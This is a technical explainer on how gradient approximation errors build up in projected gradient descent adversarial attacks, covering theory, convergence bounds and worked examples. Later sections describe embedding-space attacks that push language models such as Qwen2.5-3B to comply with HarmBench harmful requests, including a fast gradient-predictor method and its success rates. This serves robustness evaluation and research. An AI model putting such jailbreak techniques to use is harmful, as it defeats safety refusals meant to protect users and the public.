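# Gradient error in multi-step adversarial attacks: how it accumulates in projected gradient descent

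## The attack, its gradient and the cheaper replacements

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such inputs when the attacker has full access to the model. It changes the input in many small steps, and before each step it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the rate at which the model's loss rises as each pixel or other input coordinate increases. Researchers use PGD mainly to measure robustness, or how well a model withstands attack. Gradients take a lot of computation, so several groups have replaced them with estimates that take less. Each estimate has some error, and the error at one step affects where the next step begins. The errors might build up, stay level or average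 out, and which of these happens determines how far researchers can trust a robustness test that uses estimated gradients.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits, whereas networks of this kind normally misclassify about 1% of unaltered ones.

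That 0.25 is the perturbation limit, written ε, which is the largest change allowed as measured by a chosen norm. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed region is a box around the original input. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so the region is a ball. The attacker looks for the point in this region where the loss L is highest. For a classifier, L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label y. Attacks on language models often try instead to raise the score of a target output that the attacker wants.

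### One step and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, spends the whole limit in one move:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient g into +1 and every negative entry into −1. It is used because it gives the best step when the loss is a linear function of the input. In that case, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, so the largest possible increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. For logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, this single step is the most damaging change in the box. The loss of a deep network is curved, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor predictor of the loss on the far side of the box.

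PGD deals with the curvature by taking smaller steps and looking again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of robustness. In the max norm the update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed region. For a box, projection clips each coordinate outside the box to the nearest bound. PGD-10 means ten such steps.

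The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a coordinate with gradient 0.001 moves as far as one with gradient 3. Errors in an approximate gradient therefore do harm only when they change a sign, which sends that coordinate the full α in the wrong direction. Discarding the sizes usually works better than using the raw gradient. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven steps with and without the sign function on a CIFAR-10 model (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs). The signed version had pushed 86.9% of pixels to the limit by the end, against 59.1% for raw gradients, and it left the model with slightly lower accuracy (43.19% against 44.54%). They attribute this partly to the projection, since clipping after every step erases the magnitudes that a raw gradient supplies. When they kept an unclipped running total instead, raw gradients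 did slightly better than signed ones.

The step size must be large enough for the attack to cross the region in the steps available, but small enough for the gradient to stay roughly accurate over each step. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) observed that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to this choice. A random start begins the attack at a random point in the region rather than at the original input. Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points and keep the most damaging result for each input. On an MNIST model trained to resist attack, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy after one 40-step run and 90.4% after twenty such runs. Increasing a single run from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy less, to 91.8%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found higher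 attack success with three random starts per input, on all four image datasets it tested.

### Two steps by hand

In this example, the input has two coordinates, and the attack has moved them by a and b. The loss rises by 2a + b − 20ab, so its gradient is (2 − 20b, 1 − 20a). The limit ε is 0.10 in the max norm, and α is 0.06. The attack starts at the original input to keep the arithmetic simple.

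At (0, 0) the gradient is (2, 1). Both signs are positive, so the first step goes to (0.06, 0.06), where the loss is 0.108 higher than at the start. The gradient there is (0.8, −0.2), so the second sign flips and the next step goes to (0.12, 0.00). Projection pulls it back to (0.10, 0.00), where the loss is 0.20 higher. FGSM would have gone straight to the corner (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is only 0.10 higher. Two more PGD steps reach (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 0.30 higher, the maximum in the box.

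### Keeping score, and the price of a step

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack flips 45 of those 90, the success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. A weak attack misses adversarial examples, so it overstates robust accuracy. Using gradients that take less compute is likely to cause the same error.

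Each PGD step needs a forward pass, which runs the input through the model to get the loss, and a backward pass, which carries derivatives from the loss back through the layers to the input. The steps must run in sequence because each gradient depends on where the previous step landed. According to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, a dense layer with n weights takes 2n operations for the forward computation, 2n for the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and 2n for the gradient with respect to its weights. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip the last of these. Its backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as its forward pass, whereas Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the ratio in training at about two to one. Each attack step thus takes roughly as much computation as two inferences. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained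 Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, accordingly estimate that the usual 20 to 100 steps take 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary inference, and restarts multiply that further.

Evaluators do scale down their tests to save computation. Many of them rely on AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, two of them PGD variants, that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cited limited computing resources when it reduced the default 100 steps to 40 and tested on a quarter of the images. It justified the shorter attack on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and extra steps rarely break the rest.

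A short attack may be enough to test some models, but that isn't a safe general rule. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image models with exact gradients, first with 10 steps and then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack and 8.4% under the long one, while for DINO ViT-S/16 the difference was only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 models, the short attack took 2.15 GPU-hours and the long one took 41.03. This is a good reason to look for steps that need less compute instead of taking fewer steps.

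### Where cheap gradients come from

An exact gradient is the gradient of the attacked model's own loss, computed by backpropagation at the current point. A cheap gradient is anything that stands in for it, either because it costs less or because the exact one isn't available. The main sources are these:

- A trained predictor can guess the gradient from numbers that the forward pass produces anyway. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fit a linear map from a language model's hidden states (the values in an intermediate layer) to the input gradient, which removes the backward pass from the attack.
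- Successive PGD steps resemble one another, so an attack can reuse old computation. The method of Hou and colleagues keeps a layer's previous output whenever the layer's input has barely changed. Pruning saves work differently, by leaving out some of the model's weights or layers.
- Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. This speeds up both passes and adds rounding error.
- An attacker who can only query the model can nudge the input, watch the output change, and estimate the gradient from the differences. This needs no backward pass, but Ciosek and colleagues put the usual cost at hundreds to thousands of forward passes per example, so "cheap" here refers to access.
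- A surrogate model, which may be a smaller network or a separately trained copy of the target, can supply its own exact gradient for use against the target.
- Some models contain a part with no useful derivative, such as a rounding operation, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run that part normally on the forward pass and put a smooth function in its place on the backward pass. The result is called a surrogate gradient. The reuse scheme above depends on one too, because a reused output would otherwise pass back a gradient of zero.

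### Measuring the error

In the two-coordinate example, the exact gradient at the start is (2, 1). If one approximate method returns (1.6, −0.4) and another returns (−0.4, 1.6), both have a sign agreement (the share of coordinates with the correct sign) of 50%, which is what coin flips would give on average. Their cosine similarities differ. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the approximate and exact gradients, calculated as their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0.76 for the first method and 0.22 for the second, because the first gets the sign wrong on the coordinate that matters less to the loss. In one set of tests, Ciosek and colleagues measured cosines of 0.33 to 0.43 for their predictor, with sign agreement between 59.4% and 64.5%.

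Whether the error will repeat depends on the estimate's bias and variance, which neither number measures. Bias is the estimate's average minus the exact gradient, and variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. If a method always returns −0.5 for the second coordinate, whose exact value is 1, its bias is −1.5 and its variance is zero. If another method returns −1 two times in three and 5 one time in three, its average is exactly 1, so it has no bias, and its variance is 8. Averaging many draws from the second method would recover the exact gradient. But PGD takes the sign at every step before any averaging, so this unbiased method still moves the coordinate the wrong way two times in three.

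A bias that stays the same from step to step produces a persistent error, and fresh random noise at each step produces errors that are independent across steps. An error can also grow during the attack, for example if a predictor gets worse as the input moves away from its training data.

All of this describes a single step, and what happens to the attack as a whole is a separate matter. Drift is the distance between the point reached with cheap gradients and the point reached with exact ones after the same number of steps. (Huang and colleagues use the word for something else, the extra damage that an iterative attack does beyond a one-step attack.) Loss shortfall is how much lower the loss ends up with cheap gradients. The two can come apart completely. In the example, let the first step use a cheap gradient and the second an exact one:

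| First-step gradient | End point | Rise in loss | Drift (max norm) | Loss shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, (2, 1) | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap, (1.6, −0.4) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cheap, (−0.4, 1.6) | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both approximate attacks drift by the full perturbation limit, yet one of them reaches a higher loss than the exact attack. If a loss increase of 0.15 is enough to make the model err, the approximate attack with the higher loss succeeds and the other approximate attack fails.

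Real networks show something similar even without gradient error. Mądry and colleagues restarted exact-gradient PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, although the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box. Drift alone is therefore poor evidence that an attack has gone wrong. The later theory bounds the distance drifted, which still has to be translated into a statement about loss.

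### When more steps stop helping

With exact gradients, more steps normally help, with diminishing returns. In the seven-step run by Yang and colleagues, the signed attack reduced robust accuracy from 65.51% after one step to 46.74% after three, and the remaining four steps reduced it by only another 3.55 points. For the language model Qwen2.5-3B, Ciosek and colleagues report a success rate of 24.5% with FGSM and 72.1% with ten PGD steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The success rate doesn't always rise steadily. On a second benchmark, it was 22% with FGSM, 10% with two steps and 60% with ten, though with only 50 prompts these rates are very uncertain.

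Extra steps can help less when an attack uses a replacement gradient. Mądry and his co-authors also attacked their robust CIFAR-10 model with gradients from other networks. With gradients from a separately trained robust copy, seven steps cut accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 67.0% for one step. With gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 85.6% after one step and 86.0% after seven, so the extra steps didn't strengthen the attack. Ciosek and colleagues found that attacks using predicted gradients also gain less from extra steps, and they suggest that errors compound from one step to the next. That is a reasonable guess, but the smaller gain doesn't establish it, because an error that is large at every step without growing could have the same effect, as could a badly chosen step size. It remains unclear under what conditions extra steps with a replacement gradient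 stop helping, and whether accumulated error is the reason.

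## Theory: from the error of one step to the error of the attack

Suppose two attacks start at the same point, one using exact gradients and the other approximate ones. After one step, they are at slightly different points. At the second step, the approximate attack makes a new error, and it also computes its gradient at a different point, where even the exact gradient would differ. If errors compound, it is because of this difference in position. Its effect depends on how quickly the gradient varies with position, which is a property of the attacked model and not of the approximation.

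### How far apart the attacks can drift

Let f(x) be the loss at input x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, which is the smallest number for which ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all points u and v, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. A large L means that the loss curves sharply. We leave out the sign function and the projection for now, so the exact attack moves from xₜ to xₜ + η∇f(xₜ), where η is the step size. The approximate attack follows the same rule from its own position, but with an error of length at most δ in each gradient.

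Let e(t) be the drift after t steps. The old drift carries over into the next step. The exact gradients at the two positions differ by at most L·e(t), which adds at most ηL·e(t), and the new error adds at most ηδ. So

e(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηL)·e(t) + ηδ

Both attacks start from the same point, so e(0) = 0. Applying the inequality T times gives a geometric sum, which comes to

e(T) ≤ (δ/L)·((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

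The mathematical argument that errors compound rests on the bound, which for ηL = 0.1 is about 16ηδ after 10 steps and about 138,000ηδ after 100. Errors that only added up would give 10ηδ and 100ηδ.

The factor 1 + ηL is a worst case over all smooth losses. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used a similar recursion to compare two training runs whose data differ in one example, and bounded how much one gradient step can increase the distance between two points. They minimise a loss, whereas an attack maximises one, so their results for convex functions apply here to concave losses, which are shaped like a hill with no valleys. On a concave loss, a step with η ≤ 2/L never increases the distance, so the drift is at most Tηδ, which grows linearly with T. On a strongly concave loss, which curves downwards at least as much as −μ‖x‖²/2 everywhere, a step with η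 ≤ 1/L multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ. Earlier errors therefore shrink at each step, and the drift never exceeds δ/μ.

Independent errors cause less drift. If each error averages zero regardless of earlier steps, its cross term with the existing drift is zero on average, and only the squared terms remain. The mean of e(t+1)² is then at most (1 + ηL)² times the mean of e(t)², plus η²δ². The following bounds are for ηL = 0.1, in units of ηδ, and those for independent errors are root-mean-square values.

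| Loss and step size | Any errors, 10 steps | Any errors, 100 steps | Independent, 10 steps | Independent, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth loss | 15.9 | 138,000 | 5.2 | 30,000 |
| Concave | 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Strongly concave, μ = L/2 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Any smooth loss, with η ten times smaller for the 100-step attack | 15.9 | 17.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The last row matters most to anyone who plots attack success against the number of steps. An evaluator can go from 10 steps to 100 by moving ten times as far, or by covering the same path in steps a tenth as long. If ηT stays fixed, (1 + ηL)^T cannot exceed e^(ηLT), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The bound therefore stays finite however many steps the path is divided into, and here it tends to 17.2. Independent errors also average out, because the attack draws more of them over the same distance.

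Some losses attain the exponential bound. Suppose f(x) = Lx²/2 in one dimension and both attacks start at x = 0. The exact gradient there is zero, so the exact attack never moves, while an inexact attack with a constant gradient error δ moves away from it by exactly the amount in the formula. The loss rises as the inexact attack moves away, so it does better than the exact one. Small steps stretch distances between points only in directions where the loss curves upwards, and moving further out in those directions raises the loss. If both attacks instead start on the same side of the minimum and a constant error cancels half of the initial gradient, the inexact attack still increases the loss, and it reaches any distant point about seven steps later than the exact attack.

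Two attacks that use exact gradients can also separate by the same factor of 1 + ηL per step if they start at nearby random points.

### What one step gains

For the loss itself there is a more useful inequality. Smoothness implies that f(x + v) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v − L‖v‖²/2 for any step v. If the step has length s and makes an angle θ with the exact gradient g, then

gain ≥ s‖g‖cos θ − Ls²/2

If the loss were linear, the step would gain s‖g‖cos θ, and curvature can reduce that gain by at most Ls²/2. For example, with L = 2, s = 0.2 and a gradient of length 1, a step along the exact gradient gains at least 0.16. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.04 at a cosine similarity of 0.4 and to zero at 0.2.

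As an attack approaches a maximum inside the region, the gradient shrinks. Once ‖g‖ falls to Ls/(2cos θ), a step is no longer guaranteed to increase the loss. In this example, that happens at a gradient length of 0.2 for exact steps and 0.5 for steps with cosine 0.4. An attack with less accurate gradients can therefore level off at a lower loss even though its cosine never changes and no error has accumulated. On a plot of loss against steps, this would look just like compounding. Shorter steps would help, since halving s halves the gradient length at which the guarantee ends.

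If the attacker could choose the best length for every step, the guaranteed gain per step would be ‖g‖²cos²θ/(2L), which is proportional to the square of the cosine. Ciosek and colleagues measured cosines of 0.33 to 0.43 for predicted gradients, which would give 11% to 18% of the gain guaranteed for exact gradients. Real steps may gain much more, since the inequality assumes the worst curvature that L allows.

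An early weakness could also compound if a step's gain depended on the loss already reached. Yang and colleagues argue that it does. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, they prove that one step gains at most (√f_new + √f_old) times a weighted sum of the pixel changes, and they infer that a stronger attack at one step leads to a larger gain at the next. I don't think the theorem establishes this, and

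 it simplifies in a way that points in the other direction. The inequality caps the gain without guaranteeing any. And since f_new − f_old equals (√f_new − √f_old)(√f_new + √f_old), dividing both sides by the sum of the roots leaves a cap on √f_new − √f_old that doesn't involve the earlier loss at all. Measured by the square root of the loss, a slow start costs the attack what it lost at the start and nothing further.

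### What projection changes

The drift bounds still hold with projection. The ball and the box are both convex, and Hardt and colleagues prove that Euclidean projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart.

The projection also caps the drift at 2ε, because two points in a ball of radius ε can't be farther apart than that. Suppose each step is ε/4 long and each error is half as long as the gradient, so that ηδ = ε/8. With ηL = 0.1, the general bound reaches 1.99ε after ten steps and exceeds the 2ε cap from the eleventh step on. The figure of 138,000ηδ after 100 steps therefore has no practical meaning for an attack.

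Clipping can even remove drift at a pixel. If both attacks push the pixel past the same limit, clipping sets it to the same value in both. In the signed attack that Yang and colleagues ran, 74.5% of pixels were already at the limit after three steps.

Clipping can turn a small gradient error into a step that lowers the loss. Suppose the attack has reached the point (ε, 0) on the edge of a box, where the exact gradient is (10, 1) and the approximate gradient is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. But clipping blocks all movement in the first coordinate, and the approximate gradient points the wrong way in the second, so the step lowers the loss. Conversely, a low cosine similarity can be harmless if the errors fall on coordinates that clipping holds in place. Near the boundary, a cosine over all coordinates can therefore be badly misleading.

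The general inequality has the same feature. If m is the movement that remains after projection, the geometry of convex sets ensures that the cheap gradient's dot product with m is at least ‖m‖²/η. Combining this with smoothness gives

gain ≥ (1/η − L/2)‖m‖² − δ‖m‖

For small steps, the guarantee is positive only while the attack still moves by more than about ηδ per step, the farthest the error alone could move it. As clipping removes more of each step, an error of constant size matters more.

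### What inexact-gradient theory proves

Optimisation researchers have studied errors like these for decades, mostly for minimising convex functions. With the sign flipped, their results apply to maximising a concave loss. A neural network's loss isn't concave in its input, so at best the results describe an attack near a local maximum. They still show that errors don't always accumulate over the steps.

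Schmidt, Le Roux and Bach (2011), in *Convergence Rates of Inexact Proximal-Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization*, cover projected gradient steps as a special case. Let R be the distance from the start to the maximum, and A the sum of the error lengths divided by L. With steps of size 1/L, the average of the first k points falls short of the maximum loss by at most (L/2k)(R + 2A)². An early error and a late one count equally. If every error has length δ, the bound becomes

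LR²/(2k) + 2Rδ + 2kδ²/L

which falls until k = LR/(2δ), where it equals 4Rδ, and then rises. Under strong concavity their bound discounts each error geometrically with age, as the drift bound does.

The eventual rise comes from the method of proof, at least for an attack confined to a ball. *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle* (Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov, 2011) measures the error differently. Its measure, ω, is the most by which a straight-line prediction based on the approximate gradient can misjudge the function anywhere in the region, beyond the usual allowance for curvature, and is in units of loss. For plain gradient steps, the paper proves a shortfall of at most LR²/(2k) + ω, again for an average of the points visited, so the error does not accumulate. In a ball of radius ε, a gradient error of length δ corresponds to an ω of at most 4εδ. On a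 concave loss, gradient error therefore adds at most 4εδ to the bound on the shortfall of a PGD attack without the sign function, however many steps it takes and even if the errors combine in the worst possible way.

That ceiling is fairly high, so it allows a large constant loss shortfall even when the error does not accumulate. If the gradient is never longer than G, the loss can rise by at most Gε from the centre of the ball, so the guarantee is vacuous once the error reaches a quarter of G.

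Some gradient errors do much less harm. Devolder and colleagues show that an exact gradient from a point a distance r away counts as an inexact gradient with ω = Lr², provided the method uses 2L instead of L as its curvature bound. If an attack reused the gradient from one short step earlier, ω would therefore be proportional to the square of the step's length.

### Why accelerated methods differ

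Accelerated methods carry part of the previous movement into the next step. With exact gradients, their shortfall falls as 1/k² instead of 1/k. With inexact ones, Devolder and colleagues bound it by 4LR²/((k+1)(k+2)) + (k+3)ω/3, and here the error term grows with every step. For L = R = 1 and ω = 0.001, one of the settings they plot, the bounds are:

| Steps | Plain method | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
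| 10 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.334 |

The analysis by Schmidt and colleagues suggests why. Their bound for the accelerated method multiplies the error at step i by i, while their bound for the plain method gives it a weight of 1.

Better design can't remove this accumulation. Devolder and colleagues prove that if a method's shortfall with exact gradients falls as 1/k^p, its error term must grow at least as fast as k^(p−1). The proof uses functions with sharp corners, which fit the definition of an inexact gradient if L is large enough. A fast method without accumulation would minimize these functions faster than known limits allow. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes intermediate methods with a shortfall of order LR²/N^(1+p) + N^p·ω after N steps, where p here can be anything from 0 (plain) to 1 (fully accelerated).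 *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Accelerated Methods With Inexact Oracle Under Absolute Error Bound* (2024) also recommends tuning the amount of acceleration, because faster convergence brings faster accumulation.

The definition of error matters here. *On Acceleration with Noise-Corrupted Gradients* (2018) compares the definition above with an older, stricter one that limits the dot product of the gradient error with any displacement inside the region. If that limit is ξ, the accelerated method's error stays at a constant multiple of ξ. In a ball of radius ε, gradient errors of length δ satisfy the stricter condition with ξ = 2εδ. So for an attack on a concave loss, errors need not accumulate without bound, even with acceleration.

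In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) describe MI-FGSM, a momentum attack that won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition. It is an iterative version of FGSM that keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total. Tao and colleagues say the sign function and the rescaling make it unclear whether such attacks keep the benefits of acceleration, even on convex problems. By the same reasoning, it is also unclear whether these attacks inherit acceleration's accumulation of error.

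### Bias, noise and losses with many peaks

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, drop the assumption of concavity. They split the error into a bias b and random noise that averages zero. The bias satisfies ‖b‖² ≤ m‖g‖² + ζ², where m covers bias that shrinks with the gradient and ζ covers bias that doesn't. In the simplest version, the noise has a mean squared length of at most σ². Turned into ascent, their result is that a step with η ≤ 1/L raises the loss on average by at least

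(η/2)(1 − m)‖g‖² − (η/2)ζ² − (η²L/2)σ²

Proportional bias with m below 1 only slows the attack down. For example, keeping the k largest of d gradient entries gives m ≤ (d − k)/d and ζ = 0, so by this bound an attack that keeps a tenth of the entries needs at most ten times as many steps. Noise and constant bias both leave a floor, a level below which the theory can't guarantee that the average squared gradient will fall. Smaller steps lower the noise floor, ηLσ²/(1 − m), but not the bias floor, ζ²/(1 − m), and Ajalloeian and Stich give an example that attains the bias floor. This difference is the clearest theoretical reason to separate persistent errors from independent ones.

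The guarantee concerns the size of the gradient, not the loss reached, and a small gradient may mean a poor local maximum. The analysis also leaves out projection. Without projection, a constant bias can make the attack fail. In one example from the analysis, restated for an attack, the maximum is at 0, the attack starts to the right of 1, and the exact gradient there is −1. A constant bias of +2 turns this into +1, so every step moves further from the maximum, whatever the step size. In a bounded region, the same attack would stop at the edge, where the loss is lowest on that side of the maximum.

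### Errors in proportion to the gradient

Several recent papers assume that the error is at most a fraction r of the exact gradient's length, with r below 1. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic can behave like this. The error then shrinks to zero with the gradient, which removes the floor. *On Solving Minimization and Min-Max Problems by First-Order Methods with Relative Error* (2025) notes that the cosine similarity can't fall below √(1 − r²) under this assumption. Conversely, an approximate gradient at angle θ to the exact one has a relative error of sin θ once it is scaled to the best length. For cosines of 0.33 to 0.43, that error is 0.94 to 0.90, so the gradients that Ciosek and colleagues predicted could fit the assumption, but only with r close to 1.

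*Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (Vernimmen and Glineur, 2025) proves that plain gradient steps still converge for any r below 1, provided that η is less than 2/((1 + r)L). For short steps, its bound on the squared gradient after N steps is proportional to 1/(NηL(1 − r) + ½). This is the formula for exact gradients with the step size multiplied by 1 − r, so the worst errors are those that only shorten each gradient. With r = 0.9, the attack would need about ten times as many steps as with exact gradients. Errors that only shorten the gradient wouldn't affect an attack that rescales every step to a fixed length.

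Gradient error does more harm when steps are long. With r = 0.2 and η = 1/L, the formula gives a bound 24% higher than the exact one after ten steps. With η = 1.65/L, a better choice for exact gradients, the bound is 24 times as high, because an error that lengthens the gradient makes the step overshoot. A step size tuned on exact gradients may therefore work poorly with approximate ones, and the harm would look like a failure of the gradients themselves.

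In a narrow range between the short and long steps (from 1.00/L to 1.13/L when r = 0.5), the worst error also changes the gradient's direction. Zhao (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Extremizer for Relatively Inexact Gradient Descent*, constructs a function that attains Vernimmen and Glineur's single-step bound throughout this range. The function allows overshoot along one coordinate and has a constant slope along the other, and the worst error is divided between them. Zhao also proves that no function of a single variable can attain the bound in this range, so the damage an error does depends on more than its size.

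### Why the sign function needs separate treatment

Almost all of these results assume that nearby points get similar steps. The sign function violates this assumption because it jumps where a gradient entry changes sign, so no finite L holds for the step. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the second gradient entry is 1 − 20a, which changes sign at a = 0.05. Two attacks at a = 0.049 and a = 0.051 are almost in the same place, but with α = 0.06 their next steps take them 0.12 apart in the second coordinate.

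A cruder bound still holds, because neither attack moves any coordinate by more than α per step. The drift in the max norm therefore grows by at most 2α per step, and the projection keeps it from exceeding 2ε. This growth is at most linear, but it can be fast. With α = ε/5, the two attacks can be at opposite corners of the box after five steps.

The effect of sign errors on the loss depends on the total size of the gradient entries whose signs are wrong. Let W be the sum of these entries' absolute values, and ‖g‖₁ the same sum over all entries. Ignoring curvature and clipping, one signed step raises the loss by α(‖g‖₁ − 2W). If no entry is off by more than u, only entries of size u or less can have the wrong sign, so small errors change the step only in coordinates that have little effect on the loss. For an input with d coordinates, curvature can reduce the increase by up to Lα²d/2, because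 a signed step has Euclidean length α√d however small the gradient is.

There is less theory for attacks that use signed steps. Tao and colleagues point out that a signed step is not the steepest one in the Euclidean sense, and that the convergence of the iterated attack is unclear even for convex objectives. They show that this attack amounts to PGD with a separate step size for each coordinate, computed from the current gradient alone.

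### A signed attack with 60% agreement

A linear loss has no curvature, which isolates the effect of gradient errors. Suppose the loss has very many coordinates with gradient entries of equal size, and an approximate gradient gets 60% of the signs right. One full step of length ε moves 60% of the coordinates the right way and 40% the wrong way, so the gain is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of what the exact gradient achieves.

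If the attack takes steps of ε/5 and the errors are persistent, the same 40% of coordinates move toward the wrong limit at every step. The gain is 4% after one step and 20% after five. By then every coordinate has reached a limit, so the gain stays at 20%.

With independent errors, each coordinate performs a random walk over eleven positions, from −5 to +5 in units of ε/5. Each step goes the right way with probability 0.6 and the wrong way with probability 0.4, and clipping keeps the coordinate in place when a step would take it outside this range. After five steps the average gain is again 20% of the exact gain, because clipping has not yet blocked any steps. After ten steps it is 33.9%. In the long run, each position is 1.5 times as likely as the next one in the wrong direction, which gives an average position of 3.13, or a gain of 62.6%. Smaller steps raise the long-run gain, to 80% with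 steps of ε/10 and 96% with steps of ε/50.

We can represent a growing error by keeping the errors independent and setting agreement to 60% for the first ten steps and 50% from then on. After the tenth step, the walk has no preferred direction, and the earlier gain gradually disappears.

| Steps of ε/5 | Exact | Persistent | Independent | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
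| 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 48.4% | 22.3% |
| Long run | 100% | 20% | 62.6% | 0% |

Momentum would widen the gap between persistent and independent errors. If the attack adds up all its gradients before taking the sign, independent errors partly cancel, as in a majority vote, and after nine gradients 73% of the signs in the running total are right. Persistent errors make the same signs wrong at every step, so only 60% are right however many gradients are added.

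The example is rather pessimistic because it assumes that all entries are the same size. In practice, wrong signs should be more common among small entries, where they reduce the gain less. If the exact and approximate entries follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the gain from one full step equals the cosine similarity. Sign agreement of 60% then corresponds to a cosine of 0.31, so the gain is 31% instead of 20%. This model fits the predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues quite well. Their cosines of 0.33 to 0.43 would imply agreement of 61% to 64%, and they measured 59.4% to 64.5%.

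### The curves to expect

An attack succeeds on an input when the loss rises past the point where the model's answer changes, and that point varies between inputs. A higher gain therefore means a higher attack success rate, though not in strict proportion.

- Persistent error predicts a success-versus-steps curve that flattens at about the same time as the exact curve, but lower. Smaller steps don't raise the plateau.
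- Independent error predicts a curve that starts low and keeps climbing after the exact curve has levelled off. Smaller steps, with enough of them, bring it closer to the exact curve.
- Growing error predicts a curve that rises and then stalls or falls. The gap to the exact curve widens late in the attack.

In this example, later steps do harm only when the error grows. Persistent and independent error can't be distinguished in short attacks, because their columns are identical up to the fifth step. Many attacks keep the best point found so far or stop at the first success, so their success rate can't fall with more steps, and growing error would produce a plateau that looks like the effect of persistent error. Because of curvature, a step that is too long for the cosine also produces a low plateau, but this plateau rises when the steps get shorter.

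## Experiments with gradients predicted from hidden states

Ciosek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether errors compound in PGD. They ran the same attacks with exact and with predicted gradients on three language models, using one, two, five and ten steps. Because they were trying to make attacks faster rather than explain how errors build up, their results are consistent with several explanations.

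### How the predictor works

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack leaves the text unchanged and makes small changes to the embeddings to raise a score, which is the sum of the logits (raw output scores) that the model gives to a fixed target reply. A separate judge model then classifies whether the attacked model's response complies with the harmful request. A higher score makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

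To train the predictor, Ciosek and colleagues run full forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. For every token they record the hidden state at one chosen layer, together with the gradient of the score with respect to that token's embedding. They scale each gradient to length 1, so that the regression fits its direction. They then take extra FGSM steps away from each prompt, up to 30 in the settings they tried, and record the hidden states and gradients there too. Finally they fit

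ĝ = A·h + b

where h is the hidden state, ĝ is the predicted gradient, and A and b are the fitted coefficients. They use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty stabilises the fit when entries of the hidden state are strongly correlated.

During the attack, the model runs only as far as the chosen layer, and the linear map supplies the gradient for the step. On Qwen2.5-3B this produced 73.4 FGSM perturbations per second, compared with 6.3 using exact gradients. Removing the backward pass alone would only about double the speed, so most of the gain probably comes from stopping the forward pass early. Stopping early also means that the attack never computes the score it is meant to raise, so it cannot reject a step that lowers it.

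### The argument for a linear map

The theoretical case for a linear map concerns extremely wide networks with random weights. At any given input, the hidden state H and the gradient G of such a network are jointly normal over the random draw of the weights. The average of G for a given H is then

E[G | H] = μ_G + Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ (H − μ_H)

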